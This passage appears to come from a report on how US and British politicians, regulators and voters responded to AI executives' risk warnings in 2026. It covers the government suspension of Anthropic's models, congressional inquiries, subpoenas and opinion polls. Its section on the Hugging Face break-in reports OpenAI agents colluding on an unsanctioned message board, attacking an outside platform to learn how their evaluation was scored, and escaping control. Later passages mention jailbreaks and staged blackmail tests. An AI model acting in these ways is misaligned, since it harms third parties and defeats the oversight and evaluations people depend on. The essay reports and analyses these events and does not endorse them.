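Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did act against Anthropic, with an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using the company's two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone.

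The government did not specify its concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to others would halt nearly all new releases.

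Officials gave Axios a different account, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and failed, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's security agencies had strengthened their defences. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

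Transformer found it hard to tell whether the motive for the directive was safety or a wish to hurt Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that the motive was safety. Officials had no comparable dispute with OpenAI, yet two weeks after the directive they asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Altman began his announcement of the limited preview with the words "Bad news." According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

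Anthropic received an order, unlike OpenAI, which received a request, but the officials say Anthropic had already turned down a request. Concern about the models' abilities therefore explains the intervention better than the feud alone does, though the feud may help explain why the intervention was so abrupt.

Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this action did not meet that standard.

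The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework the order required, but did not publish it. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, citing Politico, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and suggested changes. A White House official said many more companies were involved. Even so, regulatory capture is a more serious worry here than with the state bills, whose text anyone could read, because three leading labs commented on rules that a new competitor might never see.

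Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked which legal authority the government was using and how a company could appeal. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price attracted customers more, but agreed that unpredictability made the problem worse. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for information about the framework. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release any information.

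Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. His proposal is fairly close to Anthropic's. The intervention therefore gave people outside the industry a new reason to want a law, because it could restrain the government as well as the labs.

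### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the company was running. No person had told them to. The evaluation group METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation was scored.

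Anthropic and Meta then checked their own records and reported that their models had escaped control too. Anthropic found three cases, which it had missed for months. Altman met lawmakers in Washington at the end of July to discuss the breach, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026).

The attack made loss of control much easier to explain to legislators because it had a named victim. Before July, the best-known examples came from staged experiments, which critics could dismiss as entrapment.

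### Demands for sworn answers

On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They based their case almost entirely on the break-ins, which they called a possible "canary in the coal mine", but also cited executives' predictions of mass unemployment. They did not mention extinction or any of the leaders' essays on catastrophic risk.

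Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also led 29 members of Congress in sending OpenAI 23 written questions, with answers due on 24 August. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, as Stanciuc reported.

OpenAI could ignore the deadline without legal consequences, because the majority party controls hearings and subpoenas. The minority has the right to call its own witnesses only once a chair has called a hearing. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting very good and productive, and spoken of a light-touch framework.

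Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg the same day, but he asked for a pause in development rather than testimony. He reminded them of their companies' promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause scaling if it outpaced the company's safety procedures, and Meta had said in 2025 that it would "stop development" if it could not reduce a critical risk. Sanders (2026) ended by threatening that the Senate would act if the companies did not. He had no majority to carry out the threat, but the promises strengthened his case because he could ask the companies to keep them without first proving that AI is dangerous.

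Josh Hawley, a member of the majority who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, told Altman on 9 September that he was opening an investigation. He asked 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October, and demanded internal documents. Axios reported that he called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and that he complained that the company's incident report left out important details.

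Hawley said "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted his inquiry into OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also quoted three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, noted that he used these warnings to bolster the inquiry. The inquiry was a response to the break-in, and the estimates used to support it came from employees, not chief executives.

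The next day Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both senators that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

Australian senators were no more successful than the House Democrats. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens invited Altman and Amodei to a hearing in Canberra on 1 October, after an OpenAI agent got into the country's Medicare statistics portal in June. Both declined, citing short notice, as Stan (2026) reported in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*. The excuse was reasonable, since the invitation had arrived only late the previous week, and Anthropic asked for another date. OpenAI planned to send its strategy chief,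 Jason Kwon, five days later to a different parliamentary committee, which had not asked for Altman.

Altman's appearance on 8 May 2025 appears to be the last time the head of a frontier lab testified to Congress. Jack Clark of Anthropic testified that June, but he does not run the company. Committees have continued to discuss AI. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Elizabeth Warren said Congress could "no longer be a bystander", according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September and invited Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in. No lab executive was due to speak, as Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

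The lab heads did meet Washington politicians, but in private and with no transcript. No member of Congress appears to have publicly questioned any of them about their most alarming statements, which date from 2026.

### September 2026

Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bipartisan bill requiring developers to include a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee on AI.

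One senior House Democrat doubted the warnings, telling Solender anonymously that extreme predictions usually make a visitor less credible and saying of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The same member supported a select committee, partly because other committees' staff would then not have to learn about AI.

On 12 September Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slower pace. Two days later Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Gold and Wu reported that Speaker Johnson largely deferred to the White House and told CNN he wanted a "partnership" with the companies. The House had four days of business left before the November elections, and Johnson used part of that time for a narrow bill on data centres.

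This is the clearest available test of how much the leaders' advocacy can influence Congress. Three rivals publicly asked for much the same thing on the same day, when interest in AI risk was unusually high, but congressional leaders did not change their plans. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that a Congress unable to pass a budget would manage to regulate AI.

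Trump went further than Congress. On 29 September he hosted the signing of the voluntary White House accord, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported in early November that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, though he also said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

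If the executives' advocacy changed anything in Washington that autumn, it was probably Trump's tone, since none of the steps taken required companies to do anything. He announced the task force five days after they joined him to sign the accord. But the elections were a month away and voters were worried about AI, so he had a reason to sound concerned whatever the executives told him.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

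Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

Sanders justified it by saying that the heads of the big AI companies publicly admit that they don't fully understand what they are building and that it is "escaping their control", ABC News reported. The first claim is a fair summary of what Amodei wrote in 2025 about how little developers know of their models' inner workings. The second is stronger than most leaders would put it, though OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents in July.

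No lab leader had asked for a bill like Sanders's, and even Amodei wanted a slower pace rather than a halt. Sanders accepted the leaders' description of the danger but rejected their remedy, which is a risk of warning the public about one's own product. The break-ins and Coxon's resignation gave him the occasion to act, but the bill's remedy is best explained by his distrust of the companies and his opposing politics. He used the leaders' own words as evidence for it.

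The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI" because it defines the forbidden traits so broadly. If that reading is correct, the bill would ban tools that millions of people already use and be even less likely to pass. Also in November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This is closer to what the labs have discussed, since Amodei's outline for a law included a speed limit on such self-improvement. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek, and again urged a ban. As of December 2026 the bill has not become law.

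### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Regulators and prosecutors can act without waiting for Congress. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the investigation had begun in the summer and that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

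FTC investigators normally take such testimony under oath and in private. Anthropic's executives may therefore have to give sworn answers to a consumer agency before they give any to Congress, and the public may never read those answers.

The FTC is using its power to enforce the law against unfair or deceptive practices. A company can break that law by overstating its safeguards to customers, so the agency has a reason to compare executives' public statements with what their engineers knew. The documents it requested suggest that the summer's incidents were the main reason for the subpoenas. The administration's feud with Anthropic could also have contributed, but the agency subpoenaed OpenAI too.

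California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The attack prompted the suit, but past warnings could matter in court. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Altman listed escaping onto other computers among the abilities to test for. OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack when its chief executive had described a similar danger to senators.

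Executives may say less about risks if they expect lawyers to use their warnings against them. That would be a loss to the public, and it is one reason to prefer laws that require disclosure of risks to lawsuits that punish companies for discussing them.

### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said AI might be close to a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In the speech, published as "We need to draw a line in the sand", he called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

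This is the government response closest to what lab leaders had been saying in the preceding months. Amodei, Kaplan and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had all warned about AI automating its own development, and had asked for outside checks or international work. The similarity doesn't prove that they influenced Burnham, who could have got the same ideas from Bengio, the break-ins or his own officials. A parliamentary committee had also called for an AI bill in September.

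Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law, Business Quarter reported. That order suits the labs, because such principles take years to negotiate and are usually not binding.

### Do incidents move governments more than essays do?

Senator Warner said of Congress in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and the record since 2025 partly supports him.

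| Action | Most likely cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turn against regulation, 2025 | Party politics | Trump repealed Biden's rules before the executives testified |
| June executive order | A demonstrated ability | It followed Mythos and covers only cyber risks |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Incident, perhaps with a political feud | The reported jailbreak; a similar request to OpenAI |
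| Casar's letters and Hawley's investigation | Incident | Both argued mainly from the break-ins |
| White House accord and task force | Unclear | They followed the executives' appeals but preceded an election |
| Ban bill | Rival politics | No lab leader wanted it |
| FTC subpoenas | Probably incident | The documents requested |
| California's lawsuit | Incident | The state's allegations |
| Manchester Compact | Unclear | It resembles the leaders' warnings |

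Incidents and demonstrations prompted most of the actions that have legal force. The leaders' appeals prompted, at most, the accord, the task force and the compact, none of which binds a company.

The comparison is a little unfair to the essays, because the labs disclosed much of the evidence. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, and OpenAI revealed its part in the break-in. Officials also learned from the warnings how to interpret events. Without years of talk about loss of control, a senator might have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary computer crime.

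Public statements have sometimes led to action without an incident. California passed its transparency law in 2025, with Anthropic's support, before any AI disaster. Coxon's seven posts also drew calls for action from more members of Congress than had signed Casar's letters about the break-ins. They may have listened because he was giving up money to speak, but he also posted two months after the attack, when his audience had just learned that AI agents could escape.

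The pattern also reflects who can act quickly. A president can sign an order in an afternoon, and a state attorney general needs only to go to court, but a federal law needs majorities in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Warner's rule does not hold for Congress, which has still passed no law in response to the Hugging Face attack, though the attack was as clear a warning as anyone could expect without casualties.

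## How the public has responded

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October 2026, most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). People can hold these views without expecting a catastrophe or trusting the executives who say AI is dangerous.

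### How many people fear extinction

Public First, a London polling firm (not the American political network of the same name), surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant, 26 percent called it moderate, and 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

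That last figure comes from Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The title considerably overstates the poll's findings, because only 37 percent chose a word stronger than "moderate" to describe the risk, and someone who calls a risk moderate is not necessarily terrified.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports even wider concern about a threat to human survival, with 38 percent of adults very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Older surveys used blunter questions. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used nearly the same wording. Earlier in 2026, YouGov asked the question about technology in general.

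| Poll | What respondents considered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, November 2023 | AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Survey reported by MarketingProfs, late 2024 | AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, earlier in 2026 | A technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
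| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Much of the difference could come from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might well be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, but not that it "will cause" the end of the human race. The 73 percent is therefore not the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone.

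The 17 percent who chose "almost certain" sound more pessimistic than any of the lab leaders, but their answers aren't directly comparable with Amodei's 25 percent because they picked a phrase, not a probability. Some may also have chosen the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI.

People also worry more about other harms from AI than about extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own. Earlier, in March 2026, 70 percent said that advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

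### Support for rules and a slower pace

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held this view, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think it was developing too fast (76 percent compared with 54 percent).

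About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Competition with China was Cruz and Trump's main argument against strict rules, so it may persuade politicians more than it persuades voters.

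Respondents can favour human control without giving anything up. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards is more useful because it included a drawback. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet such standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. The drawback was mild, though, and support might fall if it were higher bills or a Chinese lead.

Support for a pause depends on the alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 percent said AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted to continue because of the benefits. Harris voters backed a pause by 58 to 28 percent, and Trump voters by 44 to 40. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.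 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

About three-quarters of the public therefore wanted companies to do less than they were doing. But more of them chose a slower pace like Amodei's than a pause like the one in Sanders's bill.

This support is broad, but voters may not give AI much priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, who ranked AI last among 13 issues. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, commissioned the poll for a new organisation that campaigns on AI. The ranking is easier to believe because such a group would have preferred a different result. Politicians who ignore AI may therefore lose few votes, even if most voters disagree with them about it.

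### Trust in the people who warn

In the Quinnipiac poll, 45 percent of respondents had no trust at all in "the leaders of AI companies" and 29 percent did not trust them much. Only 3 percent trusted them a lot. Yet about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important.

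These results are compatible, because people can believe the lab leaders' warnings and still want someone else to manage the risk. Distrust of the companies is also a good reason to want safety standards that are independent of them.

Landymore concluded from the Politico figures that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying" and that the doubters are a loud minority. That conclusion is too generous to the executives. About a quarter of respondents chose neither answer, so only around half believed the leaders were sincere, and even they may not have thought the leaders were right.

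Both polls asked about AI leaders as a group, so neither shows whether the public trusts Amodei more than Altman, or either of them more than Zuckerberg, who rarely talks about extinction. Ratings of individuals would also be hard to interpret, because people may dislike Musk for his politics or Zuckerberg for Facebook.

People don't have much faith in politicians on AI either. Labow reports that 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of it. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats to handle it better, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job.

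### Whether opinion moved in September

Opinion was fairly stable before September 2026. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Pew's next figure, published in August 2026, was 52 percent, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) explained that concern had risen among young adults, who were worried about jobs.

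Some evidence suggests that public concern rose in September. YouGov polled Americans for the Economist from 18 to 21 September and judged that concern was increasing fast (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Fifty-three percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also grew in Britain after that month's warnings.

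But Quinnipiac found little change in whether people expected AI to do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. It asked in March and again in September, when 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good. The warnings between the two polls were about loss of control and extinction, so they may have worried people about the future without changing their views of the chatbots they use.

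YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could read the same essays and extinction statement, so the content of the warnings does not easily explain why only liberals became more concerned. Trump's support for the industry and his dismissal of the warnings may explain more of it.

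Comparing polls by different companies can suggest a change in opinion that never happened. Half of the voters in the poll for Bores's group said AI was moving too fast, and less than two weeks after Gold reported this, 64 percent of AP-NORC's respondents agreed. The 14-point gap could come from differences in method. The first poll covered registered voters and the second all adults, and pollsters also differ in how they recruit people and word the answers. Only questions repeated by the same pollster, such as Quinnipiac's, are much use for measuring change.

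Even a perfect pair of polls could not show which warning had worked. Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the call for a slower pace from Amodei, Altman and Musk all came in the week before Public First began interviewing for Politico, and Trump called the danger a hoax while the interviews were under way. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, and candidates were campaigning for the November elections. A respondent who became more worried that week could have been reacting to any of these events, or to what a friend had read about one of them.

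Some pollsters had expected events to matter more than arguments. In a discussion at The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take "a crisis" to make voters care more about AI. The magazine compared AI with abortion, an issue on which polls had not shown how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The Hugging Face attack was a small crisis of this kind, though most voters had never used the platform and nobody was hurt.

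### What experiments can add

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message, because the researcher decides who reads it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether people see AI differently when writers describe it as though it were human, for example by saying that a model "thinks". Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had 815 participants after removing those who failed a reading test.

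Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered again. Four groups read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, with or without humanlike wording. The humanlike wording made little or no difference to most answers.

A fifth group of 97 people read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", which was about catastrophe. It contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on models that resorted to blackmail in staged tests. Afterward, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

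The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the results were ten times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they had not. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. Opinions on both almost certainly changed, but Bayes factors do not measure how much, since a small change that nearly everyone makes can produce a very large factor.

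The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed views about loss of control, the topic closest to its own subject. The packet did not shift views on whether AI would replace human workers. It seems to have changed people's overall opinion of AI more clearly than their view of the particular danger it described.

The drop in confidence about testing is awkward for Amodei and Hassabis, who warn of danger to win support for compulsory tests. Readers who take the warnings seriously may conclude that the tests won't work. That conclusion has some basis, since Amodei says a model might recognise a test and behave well enough to pass.

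The result for the catastrophe packet is less secure than that of the main experiment. The researchers compared these readers' answers with their own earlier answers, not with those of people who had read neutral articles. Anyone who answers questions about AI, reads several pages of warnings and then gets similar questions can guess what the study is about. The questions on testing and loss of control also differed before and after the reading, so some of the change in answers could come from the questions. The participants were younger and more Democratic than the country as a whole, and nobody checked whether they felt the same a week later.

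Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments with headlines do have comparison groups. But neither study compared warnings from a chief executive with warnings from a scientist or an official. The material in the catastrophe packet came from an advocacy group, an AI company and a newspaper article about an independent scientist, and every reader in the group saw all of it.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could show the same paragraph to three randomly assigned groups, attributing it to Altman for one group, Bengio for another and a government official for the third. The result is hard to predict, because readers might give extra weight to an executive who criticises his own product, or discount him because they distrust AI companies. The result may also depend on the request that follows the warning. An executive who warns of danger and then asks for a law that hurts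 his company might persuade people who would ignore him if he asked for investment.

Pollsters sometimes mention a source in a question without testing how it affects the answers. In 2023 YouGov told respondents that about 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked about a six-month pause, which 69 percent supported. Mentioning the letter may have raised that number, but measuring by how much would require asking other people the same question without the mention.

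### How journalists and readers received the essays

Quartz's article about *The Adolescence of Technology* discussed Amodei's position as much as his argument. Quartz described him as speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital" and noted that the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears 12 times. It was fair about his remedies, which it called unglamorous and incremental. Its main complaint was that he wanted readers to trust one company to "both sell the engine and mind the speed limit".

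Writers on AI and its regulation engaged more with what the essay said. Mowshowitz thought Amodei had misrepresented the pessimists, and Frazier worried that legislators would confuse powerful AI with ordinary AI. Neither criticism depends on who wrote the essay, unlike Quartz's, which would apply to almost any essay by the head of an AI company, even an entirely correct one.

By September, when Amodei called for a slower pace, critics were asking what he would give up. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself, and the blogger paddo complained that Amodei had lost nothing by agreeing with Coxon. Few of them said he was exaggerating the danger, a common criticism of such warnings in 2023.

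Altman's appeal in April to "de-escalate the rhetoric" also met with scepticism. A columnist at Platformer, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, condemned the attack on Altman's home but found the call for calm hollow from someone who had "spent a decade sounding the alarm". He also thought Anthropic's Mythos model showed that the executives had been honest about new risks. He suggested that if Altman's warnings were right, everyone should expect people to panic at some point, though not violently.

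### Bad publicity or democratic accountability

Some people in the industry think the warnings are bad for AI. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control the technology. She predicted that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, replied that the company's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor who worked on the Quinnipiac poll, made the point more mildly, saying the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI".

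People thought worse of AI after reading the catastrophe packet, which gives this view some support. But the warnings are probably not the main reason for AI's poor reputation. Many people worry about their jobs, and a more optimistic account of extinction risk would not make those jobs safer. Dresser's own company had also called superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" five months before her memo.

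Amodei regards public concern as democratic accountability at work, and the Platformer column largely agrees. It argues that the people building AI helped create the public's dislike of it by saying for years that it was coming and that it was dangerous, and that journalists did not invent this dislike. The column concludes that if companies ask the public to accept the risk, they should at least "let the rest of us have a vote".

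If the warnings are accurate, the case for making them is stronger than the industry's complaint about them. A carmaker should disclose a brake fault even if it sells fewer cars as a result. The complaint is fair only where a warning exaggerates the risk, in which case the warning should be corrected.

Voters have so far had few ways to turn their concern about AI into accountability. They ranked AI last when they chose among issues, and many trust neither party to handle it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press in a story published by Fortune, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."
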